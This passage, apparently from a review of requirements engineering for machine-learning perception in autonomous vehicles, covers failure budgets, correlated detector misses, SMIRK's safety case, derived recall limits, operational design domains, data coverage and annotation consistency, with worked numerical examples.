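They also changed the training of SparseDrive, a model that plans a car's path from its sensor readings, so that errors on the near side of an object counted for more. On recorded drives, its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. Its standard detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a team that targeted only that score would have chosen the version that collided more often.

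A target for a weighted average allows any single failure if the other results are good enough. A limit on the worst error would be closer to a safety property. Kaul and colleagues report the worst error for each system, but it reached the maximum of 10 m/s² for all three systems on both datasets, so it did not distinguish them.

Liao and colleagues' score is based on a condition that a verifier could use, although they don't present it that way. For each object, the predicted box must cover the real object as seen from the car and must not lie farther away than the object does. They turn this true-or-false condition into a graded score and average it, but one could instead require the condition to hold for every image in a stated set. A verifier would then need to be given the real object's location in each image, and that information does not exist for unlabelled images.

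## Can a system's safety goal be turned into a requirement on the model?

To tell a detector's developers which misses matter, a team has to start from the safety goal for the whole car and work out how often, and in what situations, the detector may fail. Of the 19 engineers Habibullah and colleagues interviewed, 17 discussed this kind of requirements breakdown, and they disagreed about whether it works for machine learning.

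One practitioner described the usual procedure, which starts with a top requirement, such as that the car collides with an object no more than once in a billion hours. Engineers then sketch a functional architecture, a diagram of the jobs the car has to do, such as sensing and braking, and give each job its own requirement. They turn the sketch into a more technical one and keep dividing it into smaller pieces.

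Another engineer said their team avoids requiring any single algorithm to be nearly perfect. The team runs several algorithms in parallel on different sensors and divides the problem so that it is "very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian".

One engineer in the industry rejected the whole approach because it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". The engineer expected to start with a rough set of requirements and learn from road tests how the car should behave. Another practitioner thought classical methods still suit most of the car but are hard to apply to the learned "black box".

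These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. The engineer with the billion-hour goal was dividing up a failure rate, which takes arithmetic and some assumptions. The engineer who said a safety goal couldn't be broken down was talking about describing correct behaviour, which nobody can do for a street scene.

Dividing up a rate is also difficult. The engineer who recommended redundancy could estimate the accuracy a function needs from its requirements, but only the developers knew enough about the software to take the next step. This engineer said that things easily get lost in so many translations. The last translation, from the model to its data and labels, is the least precise.

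Engineers also need to trace a system's failures back to their causes. One interviewee said that when a car misses its targets, it is hard to find the module responsible, and sometimes each module works but the combination behaves strangely. Another said that a small error around an ML component can degrade the whole system completely instead of slightly. Both problems matter when engineers divide a failure rate among the parts, because they can't check a part's share without knowing which failures it caused.

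### A failure budget

Some illustrative figures show what redundancy can achieve. Suppose the goal is one collision in a billion hours, and that once every 1,000 hours the car meets a dangerous encounter, in which it will hit someone unless it detects them and brakes. The tolerable failure rate per encounter is then

10⁻⁹ per hour ÷ 10⁻³ encounters per hour = 10⁻⁶ per encounter

or one in a million, even if the brakes and everything else never fail. A single detector is unlikely to be that good. But if the car has two separate channels, say one using a camera and one using a laser scanner, and each fails in one encounter in 1,000, both fail together in

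10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

of encounters, which just meets the budget. A requirement of 99.9% per encounter looks much more achievable than 99.9999%.

The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. Suppose instead that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that defeats both. The joint failure rate becomes

0.01 × 10⁻³ + (0.99 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

which is about eleven times the budget, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. Better channels help less than one might expect. If each failed half as often, with the same 1% shared, the car would still exceed the budget about five times over. To meet it, the channels could share no more than about one failure in 670.

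Different kinds of sensor sometimes compensate for each other's errors. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) gives the example of exhaust fumes on a cold day, which can register as solid on a laser scanner but not on a camera. But neither sensor can detect a child hidden behind a parked van, and two networks trained on the same badly labelled images may learn the same mistakes.

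The budget therefore needs a limit on shared failures as well as on each channel's own failures, and the shared limit is much harder to check. With the figures above, the two channels would fail together about once in 90 million hours of driving. The budget also assumes one dangerous encounter every 1,000 hours. If they happened every 100 hours, the budget per encounter would be ten times smaller.

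### From an encounter to an image

Developers usually measure a detector on single images, but an encounter with a pedestrian produces many. At ten images a second, a three-second encounter produces 30. Suppose a detector has 99% recall on single images, and the car fails only if the detector misses the pedestrian in all 30.

If the misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.01³⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. If the detector misses the same one pedestrian in 100 every time, the chance is 10⁻². A 99% recall requirement therefore allows both a car that would practically never fail this way and one that fails this way 10,000 times more often than the budget permits.

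Real detectors fall in between, because successive images of a scene look much alike and a trained network tends to treat similar images similarly. The test results that Borg and colleagues published for SMIRK give some idea of how strongly its misses cluster. In the final test, the detector on its own missed the pedestrian in 210 of about 152,000 held-back images that showed someone within 80 metres. The team counted 201 sequences of five consecutive images with two or more misses, compared with the three or so that would be expected if the misses had fallen at random.

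### Where SMIRK's percentages came from

SMIRK's safety case, the structured argument that its learned part is acceptably safe, covers the whole chain from hazard to test. The team split the "if, and only if" requirement on braking in two. The "if" became the four-second requirement on the detector, and the "only if" became a requirement to reject images that do not resemble the training data. They then set numerical limits:

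| Measure | Limit | Final test result, with the check for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 2.3% |
| Error in the pedestrian's position | At most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst |

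The team took the four-second threshold from an earlier braking system and confirmed it by calculating braking distances at different speeds. The 93% comes from a worked example in AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on safety cases for machine learning, and the team then checked that SMIRK could reach it. An earlier paper inspired the limits on misses and false positives, and the team adapted most of the other requirements from a published set for detecting pedestrians at crossings. The top-level requirement doesn't include a tolerable collision rate, so the team could not have calculated any of the percentages from it.

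The limit on sequences shows how easily a number can change between a requirement and its test. The written requirement is that the detector misses a pedestrian no more than once in 99% of five-image sequences, so at most 1% of sequences may have more than one miss. The test allowed 3%. SMIRK's result of 2.3% passes the test but does not meet the requirement as written.

The 93% "accuracy" is the number of correct detections divided by the total number of images, including about 5,900 without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%.

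A system can also meet the limits despite a serious weakness. Adding the check for unfamiliar images cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it raised misses from 210 to 2,972, all but 45 of them of people within 50 metres. More than nine in ten of the additional misses were of one figure, a construction worker, whom the team had deliberately kept out of the training images. SMIRK is supposed to find pedestrians whatever they look like, but that requirement has no numerical limit, and the overall miss rate stayed well under 7%.

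In the running system, the check also makes misses cluster, because it is designed to keep rejecting an object it has once rejected as unfamiliar, whatever later images show. A single wrong rejection can therefore make the system miss the object for the whole encounter, and a limit on misses per image does not control how often that happens.

For traceability, Borg and colleagues drew up a table linking their 12 requirements on the learned part to 19 requirements on data. A reviewer can use it to find a requirement that nobody has addressed, but a link doesn't show that the data are good enough or that a percentage is low enough. The table lists the requirement on five-image sequences as unrelated to data, although gaps in the training images are one likely reason a detector would miss the same person repeatedly.

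Other teams leave the same step unexplained. Pai examined the published pedestrian-crossing requirements that SMIRK adapted and found little explanation of how their values follow from safety objectives. Hawkins, who led the work on AMLAS, also published a 2025 survey with Roudposhti, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*. According to Pai, the survey identifies various matters that such requirements should address, but does not specifically cover how to derive them from the system's safety objectives.

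### From a safety objective to 90% recall

Pai's own method does derive a number. The example is a system that warns an aircraft's crew when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A network looks for the sign in each camera image, and a short program decides from several images whether a sign is really there. The derivation has five steps:

1. **Set the objective for the aircraft.** Aviation guidance allows a failure with minor effects about once in 1,000 flight hours. A missing warning counts as minor because the pilots are also looking for signs.
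2. **Divide it among the parts.** Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Sign detection receives an allowance of 4 in 10,000 per flight, which becomes 2 in 10,000 after adjusting for an average of two signs and four hours per flight.
3. **Work out how many images there are.** The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and brakes at up to 6 m/s², the pilot needs three seconds to react, and the network must find signs from up to 85 metres away. These figures and the rate at which the network processes images lead to a group of 12.
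4. **Choose a rule for combining them.** The program confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images, so the system fails if the network misses it in seven or more.
5. **Solve for the miss rate.** If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the chance of failure is

P(failure) = sum from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

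where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result stays within 2 in 10,000 as long as p is below about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which means a recall of at least 90% per image. At that value the formula gives about 5 failures in 100,000.

This is a real derivation, and anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and recalculate. The resulting requirement is surprisingly lenient because the formula assumes that misses in different images are independent. Under that assumption, a network that misses one sign in ten gives a system that misses about one in 20,000. If the network missed the same signs in all 12 images, the system would fail one time in ten, or 500 times as often as the objective allows. For the invented budget of one failure in a million encounters, the formula would require a recall of only about 94.5% from a pedestrian detector.

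Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but replies that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, which testers must then check on realistic sequences of images. This answer is sound only if they check the whole group of 12 against the objective of 2 in 10,000, because a network with 90% recall can still break the objective. To be 95% confident that the group meets it, testers would need about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a single failure. The 90% recall figure is useful to developers as a guide, but it is not evidence that the system is safe.

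Engineers using the method have to decide how serious a failure is, how many signs an aircraft meets and how many detections confirm a sign. An earlier analysis of the same braking system required five detections instead of six and accepted a miss rate of 19% per image. By Pai's formula, that combination would fail about 4 times in 10,000, twice the allowed rate. Pai also leaves out false alarms, and says this makes the requirements too optimistic.

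Engineers can avoid the formula by simulating the whole system. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) describes a method for an aircraft that detects others by camera and steers to avoid them. The designers set a maximum probability of failure. The method searches for combinations of properties, such as detection probability and field of view, that keep the simulated aircraft's failure probability below that limit. It needs far fewer simulations than running many random ones for every combination on a grid.

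This produces a range of acceptable detectors, so the designers can trade one property against another. But the simulator has to generate the detector's errors. If it draws each miss independently when real misses come in runs, its results will be wrong for the same reason as the formula's.

### People as the standard

Another approach is to compare the model with people instead of using a failure rate. One interviewee told Habibullah and colleagues that each car has to do better than a human driver, even in situations nobody has seen before, and that people handle such situations very well.

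Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned the comparison into requirements that a program can check. Their principle is that if a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the model's either. To find out which changes people tolerate, they altered photographs, some with cars and some without, in eight ways, such as adding frost, blurring or changing the brightness. They used an existing measure of visual information to score the loss in each altered image, where 0 means no visible loss and values near 1 mean that little information is left.

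About 2,000 people took part. Each saw an image for a fifth of a second and had to say whether it showed a car. The researchers sorted the answers by the amount of change and looked for the point at which people became significantly less accurate. For frost, this was 0.84. The resulting requirement is

accuracy on frosted images with a score up to 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original images

A companion requirement concerns consistency. It compares the model's answers before and after the change, so nobody has to label the test images.

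None of the 13 networks the researchers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The researchers attribute this to the networks' training, which did not cover the full range of changes that people tolerate, but the test also seems to be part of the reason. ResNet-50, a widely used network, was right on 99.5% of the original images and 99.1% of those with added noise. The difference of 0.45 percentage points had a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass with that much uncertainty, a network would have to score a point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which is impossible for one that scores 99.5% on the originals. A larger test would be fairer because it would reduce the uncertainty.

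The method gives a measured limit on how much variation the model must handle, which SMIRK's requirement on appearance lacks. But it doesn't set a minimum for how well the model must perform in the first place. In one of the researchers' examples, a network that recognises only one image in three passes because it does equally badly before and after the change. The requirement also applies to average accuracy, so it permits any individual miss, and nothing connects it to a rate of collisions.

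The limits are specific to the images too. For frost, the threshold fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when the researchers switched to a collection of much smaller images, so a carmaker would need new experiments with images from its own cameras. Engineers must also choose which image changes, such as frost, to include. Hu and colleagues started with 50, judged 45 relevant to safety and tested eight. Engineers must then decide whether human performance after seeing a photograph for a fifth of a second is a good enough standard for a car that has a pedestrian in view for three seconds.

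### A separate figure for each situation

A single recall figure also doesn't account for driving conditions. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes that a requirement on perception should specify how far away the system must detect things, how uncertain it may be and how quickly it must respond, with different values for different driving scenarios. Engineers would set these values based on the crash risk that a wrong answer creates in each scenario.

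Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, provide a way to measure performance in this form. They divide the conditions in which the car operates into situations, such as rain at night, and count how often the detector finds or misses an object in each. Their estimate for a situation is

(found + 1) ÷ (found + missed + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate away from 0% and 100% when there are few cases. The overall figure weights each situation by how often it occurs. When the car cannot identify its situation with certainty, the method splits the evidence, so a miss might count as 0.8 of a miss in one situation and 0.2 in another.

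They tried this with a detector on a public collection of driving images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The fog hardly affects the overall figure because it accounts for only 22 of nearly 25,000 people. But if one dangerous encounter in 1,000 took place in such fog and the car failed in three-quarters of those, these failures alone would amount to 750 times the one-in-a-million failure budget. With only 22 cases, though, the true recall in fog could plausibly be anything from about 10% to 45%. Herd and colleagues suggest that an engineer should either keep the car out of such conditions or collect more data in them.

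The method estimates how well a detector performs, but engineers still have to get the required level of performance from somewhere else and choose the situations. Within each situation, the calculation still treats all misses alike, and Herd and colleagues warn that misses may cluster in a group that the situations do not separate, such as people in dark clothes at night. Finer divisions would help, but the number of situations multiplies quickly. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations, most of which would have little or no data. The overall figure also leaves out any situation that nobody listed.

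Herd and colleagues do not expect a complete calculation for a whole car. They say that in current industrial practice, statistical evidence for an entire system is usually neither available nor required, and safety cases combine numbers for some components with reasoned argument for the rest. If so, the engineers who report that they can't derive every requirement from the top-level safety goal are describing normal practice.

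### Revising the requirements after failures

The engineer who planned to start with rough requirements and learn from tests was describing a different order of work, in which failures come first and help determine the requirements. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, give this approach a structure. They start with the goal that pedestrians can cross safely and divide it in the traditional way. The perception software must always detect the crossing, the brake controller must brake when there is a crossing, and both depend on the assumption that the crossing is visible.

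They then automatically generate driving scenes, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, and run them in a simulator to look for cases in which the car fails to brake properly. In their example, the failures included scenes with children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. For each group of failures, the team can change the system, for instance by retraining the model, make the requirement more precise, or write down an unstated assumption, such as a limit on how thick the fog may be.

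This makes some failures easier to trace, because each leads back to a particular goal or assumption. However, the example has only one learned component and one brake controller that follows fixed rules. A production car has many more parts that could be responsible, which was the difficulty Habibullah and colleagues' interviewee described.

Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim to find every failure, since the search covers only the kinds of variation built into the scene generator. Under the third option, a team can exclude any failure by declaring the conditions out of scope, but a pedestrian in thick fog is in just as much danger when the specification excludes fog. Narrowing the conditions makes people safer only if the car can detect when it is outside them and then stops driving itself.

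## Why are requirements on data and operating conditions vague?

Engineers train a detector on one set of images and test it on another, so somebody has to specify both sets. A data requirement is a condition on these images, for example that a fifth of them show a street at night. In the ten interviews by Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 117 of the 194 statements were about specifying training data.

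One function developer recalled a decision to "collect data under varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" A test engineer wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Another interviewee described a requirement that images contain a road, but it did not specify what kind of road.

Six of the ten said that requirements on data variety, and criteria for when a dataset is complete, were missing. Four said they lacked guidelines for selecting data, and three were unsure which operating conditions the data had to cover. Without guidelines, people select data according to what the researchers call "grown habits", which nobody has properly documented.

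Some teams do state data requirements in numbers. An interviewee in Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues' study of car perception systems said that their team writes Word documents that specify the distribution and quantity of data to collect. Justifying the numbers is harder than writing them down, because a safety goal such as a maximum collision rate doesn't determine what share of the images should show rain.

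### Measuring variety

Malleswaran and Dinakaran (2022), in *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, give a fuller account of the same ten interviews, which they conducted for a master's thesis. One interviewee, a researcher, suggested entropy as a measure of variety. If the images fall into n categories with shares p₁ to pₙ, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ × log₂ pₙ)

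A collection that is half day and half night has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is 95% day has about 0.29 bits.

But someone has to choose the categories before calculating entropy. A collection of images in which half the pedestrians wear dark coats and half light ones also has an entropy of 1 bit, even if every image shows a sunny afternoon. Entropy is also highest when all the shares are equal, even if some conditions are more common or more dangerous than others. The researcher who suggested entropy said that measuring variety is extremely difficult and that he didn't really have an answer.

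Suppose a team chooses three features for its pedestrian detector: the light, the weather and who the pedestrian is. It collects images of 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 20% appear at night, 15% in rain and 5% in snow, while 5% are children and 1% are wheelchair users. If these features occur independently of one another, the collection looks like this:

| Conditions | Other pedestrians | Children | Wheelchair users |
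|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 6,016 | 320 | 64 |
| Clear, night | 1,504 | 80 | 16 |
| Rain, day | 1,128 | 60 | 12 |
| Rain, night | 282 | 15 | 3 |
| Snow, day | 376 | 20 | 4 |
| Snow, night | 94 | 5 | 1 |

This collection would satisfy a requirement for at least 20% night images, 5% snow and 5% children, but it is too small to test most of the combinations. To show with 95% confidence that recall in one combination is at least 99%, the team would need the detector to find 299 pedestrians there without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. Only five of the 18 combinations contain that many. At these proportions, the team would need about three million pedestrians to get 299 wheelchair users on snowy nights. No similar formula gives how many the team would need for training.

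Each new feature multiplies the number of combinations. Distinguishing three distances would raise it from 18 to 54, adding three levels of how much the pedestrian is hidden would raise it to 162, and adding three types of road would raise it to 486. The pedestrians must also come from separate encounters, since 299 successive frames of one child are close to a single test.

A team could instead require only that every pair of values occurs together. Ten features with three values each have only 405 such pairs. However, a collection can contain children at night, children in snow and snowy nights without containing a child on a snowy night.

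Features in real data are correlated. If all of a team's snow images come from one city, the team can't conclude from good results on them that the detector works in snow elsewhere. One of Malleswaran and Dinakaran's interviewees warned against neglecting such correlations.

Even a full table leaves variety within each cell. One engineer asked Habibullah and colleagues whether to divide up the possible images of children by the size of the box around the child or by the surroundings. The engineer also asked how to tell whether a dataset has enough children and enough variety among them. Someone can always add another feature, so the list has no natural end.

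Teams have to choose which data to collect because they can't collect everything. The researcher who suggested entropy said that a one-gigabit connection can't carry the recordings from a fleet of vehicles to the data centre. He called the task a "two-sided optimization" of variety and amount. Without a deliberate choice, datasets tend to contain mostly easy conditions. An interviewee in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* said that most datasets show sunny weather and that models perform poorly in rain or at night.

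### The conditions the system is meant for

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is meant to work. It should determine which features and values belong in the table. For example, if the ODD of an emergency brake excludes snow, six of the 18 combinations can be removed.

ODDs came up in all seven of Habibullah and colleagues' sessions, and 12 of the 19 participants discussed them. One participant described sorting camera images by the conditions in the ODD to find out which conditions are missing. If the model does badly at night or in snow, the team selects more images from those conditions. Some gaps are hard to fill even when the team knows about them. Images of animals are rare, for example, so engineers have to search the recordings for the few frames that contain one.

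An ODD gives the limits of the data but not the proportions. If it includes rain, the team has to collect rainy images, but a dataset with 2% rainy images and one with 20% would both comply. The team could match how often it rains where the cars will drive, collect more because rain makes accidents likelier, or keep adding rainy images until the detector performs well enough on them. These methods give different proportions, and the ODD doesn't specify which to use.

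One participant told Nahar, Lewis and colleagues that the model team couldn't decide which data were in scope because it was unsure of the model's intended domain.

Requirements on operating conditions are vague partly because engineers discover the operational design domain (ODD) during development. An interviewee told Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues that the team looks for events that trigger bad behaviour, then changes the function or adds a limitation to it. The limitations make up the ODD, and the team repeats the process until it can accept all the remaining triggering events. This is reasonable, because engineers who find that their camera can't pick out pedestrians in thick fog should exclude thick fog from the ODD.

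The specification is also circular. The data depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the model's abilities depend on the data, and the ODD depends on the model's abilities. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues list the ODD's dependence on the available data among their 17 challenges. A team has to start with a guess, and the final ODD may partly reflect where its test cars happened to drive.

Several of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees also raised the problem of detecting when the car has left its ODD (ODD exit detection). The researchers explain that engineers have to specify what the car should detect in its surroundings, how, and how accurately.

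Fog, for example, is hard to specify in an ODD. People write terms such as "heavy fog", but the car has only sensor readings, and fog impairs the camera it would use to judge the fog. The car must also detect fog early enough for the driver to take over. If that takes ten seconds, a car at 70 km/h travels about 194 metres in that time, so it would have to detect a fog bank from at least that far away.

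A test for whether the system has left its operational design domain (ODD) doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought to list, such as smoke from a burning field. A check for unfamiliar images might catch the smoke, but it can also reject things that belong inside the ODD, as SMIRK's check did with a construction worker.

### Rare cases

Engineers also describe operating conditions through scenarios. A scenario is a particular course of events, such as a child running out between parked cars at dusk, and one ODD can include many. Scenarios and edge cases (rare or ambiguous situations) came up in six of Habibullah and colleagues' seven sessions.

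Engineers can list scenarios they imagine or scenarios that test cars record, but both methods tend to miss rare cases. An interviewee in the study of annotation errors pointed out that nobody can write guidelines for unknown scenarios.

Recording more traffic does little to cover rare situations. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation and a car meets each kind once in a million kilometres on average. It then meets a rare situation of some kind about every 1,000 kilometres. Test cars that record 100,000 kilometres in total will meet about 95 of the 1,000 kinds, so about nine in ten of the rare situations that customers later meet will be of a kind missing from the recordings. Doubling the distance would raise the number of recorded kinds to only about 181.

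The average composition of the data does not reveal this problem. In the example, one kilometre in a thousand contains a rare situation, so a dataset can match ordinary traffic almost perfectly and still lack most of the rare situations.

Engineers usually fill the gap with simulation, which is cheap and can create scenes that would be too dangerous to stage. At the workshop held by Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, simulation received four votes and experiments such as planned test drives received one, though so few votes don't mean much. But Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees said that realistic simulation needs data from real cases, which engineers can't safely gather for the most dangerous ones. A simulator also produces only the kinds of event that someone has built into it.

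### Inconsistent labels

Annotators, the people who label the images, also add vagueness. An interviewee told Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues that hundreds of annotators had interpreted the specification differently, so the same type of object had one class in one image and another in the next. The interviewee considered this a bigger problem than a box whose edge is two pixels out, which is easy to focus on.

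At the workshop, annotation consistency received five of 31 votes and pixel precision received none. The researchers recommend that companies concentrate on consistency, but their evidence is weak. The two supporting quotations appear to come from the same group interview, and the researchers did not measure the effect on a model.

Simple arithmetic supports them, at least for large objects. If an annotator draws a box 40 pixels wide and places it two pixels too far left, the drawn box and the correct one still share 38 of the 42 pixels of width they cover together. A detector trained on such boxes will locate objects almost correctly.

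Inconsistent class labels do more damage. Suppose annotators label people on e-scooters as pedestrians in 70% of images and as riders in 30%. If nothing in the images explains the difference, a network trained with the usual classification loss does best by giving each such person a 70% probability of being a pedestrian. A car that acts only on probabilities above 80% would then ignore them all. In testing, a detector that called all these people pedestrians would be wrong 30% of the time according to the labels, so nobody could show that it meets a 99% target.

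Pixel errors are sometimes harmful, though. If the box around a distant pedestrian is ten pixels wide, the same two-pixel shift leaves the correct and shifted boxes overlapping in only eight of the 12 pixels they cover together. The direction of the error matters as well. An interviewee in the study of annotation errors warned that boxes drawn too small cause problems for collision avoidance.

### Why annotators disagree

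One interviewee told Nahar, Lewis and colleagues about labelling companies that received the same specification and "widely disagreed on labels" where it was unclear. This is one person's experience, but examples from the car industry show how easily such disagreement can arise. One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees had annotators record whether each vehicle was in the car's own lane. The annotators were confused about which lane the car is in while it changes lanes and which line counts where the road has two.

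More detailed instructions help only up to a point. An interviewee in *RE for AI in Practice* said "you cannot have very concise guidelines" and also cover every scenario, and another called images "inherently ambiguous". In the study of annotation errors, a perception expert complained about 140-page guidelines. Annotators without time to read them will fall back on their own judgement, which the guidelines were meant to prevent.

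Labels also tend to be worst where data are scarcest. Interviewees told Habibullah and colleagues that annotators often label edge cases inconsistently and may mark people less accurately on a rainy night than by day. A team that collects rare examples of children on snowy nights may therefore get poor labels for them, yet those examples will count the same in its coverage table as well-labelled ones.

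### Quality against quantity

Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues report that their interviewees agreed annotation costs rise in proportion to the number of images but exponentially with label quality. Nobody supplied figures, so "exponentially" probably means "very steeply". As a hypothetical example, annotators with 1,000 hours could label 180,000 images at 20 seconds each or 60,000 at a minute each.

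Whether it is better to spend money on more images or on more accurate labels depends on the kind of labelling error. If annotators make random slips, a larger dataset partly compensates, because most labels for any type of object are still right. If they all overlook people in dark clothes at night, additional images will have the same error. A requirement for 95% correct labels doesn't distinguish these cases, just as a recall target doesn't distinguish harmless misses from dangerous ones.

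Interviewees in *RE for AI in Practice* described how budget limits affected data labelling. One said their team had cut manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. Another said that correcting errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as proper labelling would have.

Image quality is hard to specify even though engineers can measure it. One interviewee told Habibullah and colleagues that they can set objective requirements on sharpness, but that the effect on the performance of an ML algorithm is "not at all linear". Part of the reason is that the same blur obscures distant objects more than near ones. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 113 pixels high at 15 metres but only 23 at 75 metres. A blur of five pixels hardly alters the nearer figure but can make the farther one unrecognisable. The effect also depends on whether the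 training images included blurred ones, so a team must fix the distance and the training data before it can work out how sharp the images must be.

### Specifying data in rounds

Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues advise companies to accept that they can create a data specification only iteratively. One interviewee described a process in which the team records data, has them annotated and trains a model. The team then compares how common each class is with how accurately the model recognises it, and asks the people who select data to look for more examples of the weak classes. It also collects more images like those for which the model's estimated uncertainty is high.

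This improves on guessing the proportions by using measurements, but it works only for weaknesses that show up in those measurements. If nobody has recorded which pedestrians are children, the team can't see that the model is bad at finding them. Selecting images by uncertainty also misses those where the model is confidently wrong.

The team still needs a rule for when to stop. If it adds difficult images to the test set, the overall score no longer estimates how often the detector fails on the road, unless the team weights each condition by how often it occurs. The resulting specification describes the data that were enough for one model, and a new model may need different data.

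One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees prepares for such changes by specifying many classes from the start. A team can later merge "child" and "adult" into "pedestrian" with a line of code, but it would have to relabel the images to split "pedestrian".

Another interviewee's team is using a scenario database to study how scenarios are distributed in real traffic. The team tries to derive high-level requirements from that distribution, then uses the same scenarios as tests. The database gives the team proportions it can justify, at least for common events. But the database comes from recorded driving, so it has the same gaps as the recordings. The interviewee did not say how well the method has worked.

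### DARS

The most detailed proposal for annotation appeared in December 2025. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose two documents. The carmaker, its supplier and the annotation company first fill in a negotiation card for each dataset. It records what the system is for, the conditions and proportions the data must cover, legal limits, classes and tools, quality checks, and who may change the rules. They then write individual rules in a fixed form:

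When *stimulus*, in *context*, the annotator shall *action*, with *constraint*.

Each rule also has a reason, a test and a picture, and refers back to the part of the card that it serves.

Their example is an emergency brake for city traffic, with details taken from SMIRK's safety case. The system has to distinguish pedestrians from riders, because someone on an e-scooter moves faster and the car must brake earlier. A person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. A person in a wheelchair counts as a rider but gets an extra label, because wheelchairs are usually slower. Annotators ignore a reflection in a shop window, since training on it could make the car brake unnecessarily. If a pedestrian's legs are hidden, annotators draw the box around the whole estimated body, because the software that predicts the person's path needs the position of the feet.

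These rules would settle several of the disagreements that interviewees described. They work because a person reads them. An annotator can apply the rule "any live person on foot" to most images without further help, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The stated reasons should also help with cases that no rule covers.

The card is less successful on variety. In the example, at least 10% of the road users must be in wheelchairs, 15% on e-scooters and 5% children, and at least 5% must be more than half hidden. Peng and colleagues don't explain how they chose these percentages. A dataset could meet all of them without including any children who are more than half hidden. The example also sets no share for night, rain or snow, so it wouldn't answer the test engineer's question about darkness.

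The planned checks are also fairly weak for small groups. The annotation company delivers 1,000 images a week, and the customer checks 10% of them. If each image shows three road users and 5% of these are children, the weekly check covers about 15 children. If annotators overlooked one child in ten, the customer would find no missed children in about one week in five.

Peng and colleagues evaluated DARS by working through this example and checking the two documents against a list of 18 common annotation errors and their 44 causes. They judge that the card addresses 29 of the causes and the rules address 18, with some overlap, and that DARS addresses at least one cause of every error. They acknowledge that their own bias may have affected this comparison, and that the documents can't prevent tired annotators from making mistakes.

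The list of errors comes from the 19 interviews in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, and two of the researchers worked on both papers. That study reduced 64 candidate errors to 18 by dropping those that interviewees mentioned three times or fewer. The comparison therefore covers the errors interviewees mentioned most often and could miss a rare but dangerous one.

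The paper reports positive informal feedback from industry partners but no trial with annotators. The comparison shows that the documents have a place for most of the known problems, but it doesn't test whether people who use them produce better labels. In a fairly simple trial, two groups could label the same difficult images, one with ordinary guidelines and one with DARS, and researchers could measure how often the members of each group agree.

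## Who is supposed to write the specification?

The negotiation card in DARS depends on a carmaker, its supplier and an annotation company meeting to agree on rules. In practice, whoever runs the project or builds the model usually has to start that discussion and decide what the ML component must do.

In the survey reported in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, 56% of the 170 respondents who answered said that project leads handle requirements in their organisation, and 55% named data scientists. About 30% named business analysts, but only 11% named requirements engineers, whose job is to find out what customers and others need and write it down. Respondents could name more than one role, and many must have done so, because these four shares add up to about 150%.

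A third of the respondents were data scientists and only two were requirements engineers. People notice their own work more than other people's, so the survey may overstate how much of this work data scientists do. Alves, Villamizar and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil*, analysed the 72 respondents in Brazil separately and found that 61% mentioned data scientists and 50% mentioned project leads. The larger survey includes these 72 people, so this result isn't independent evidence, and with so few respondents the gap could be due to chance.

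Vogelsang and Borg observe that data scientists make most of the decisions about an ML component, including what training should reward, which data to use and how to check the result. They argue that these decisions belong to requirements engineers because making them requires understanding the business and what customers and users need. Suppose a data scientist removes the blurriest 1% of images from a pedestrian dataset because their labels are unreliable, and the detector's score goes up. If most of those images show rainy nights, the data scientist has also decided, probably without noticing, how well the car will protect people in those conditions.

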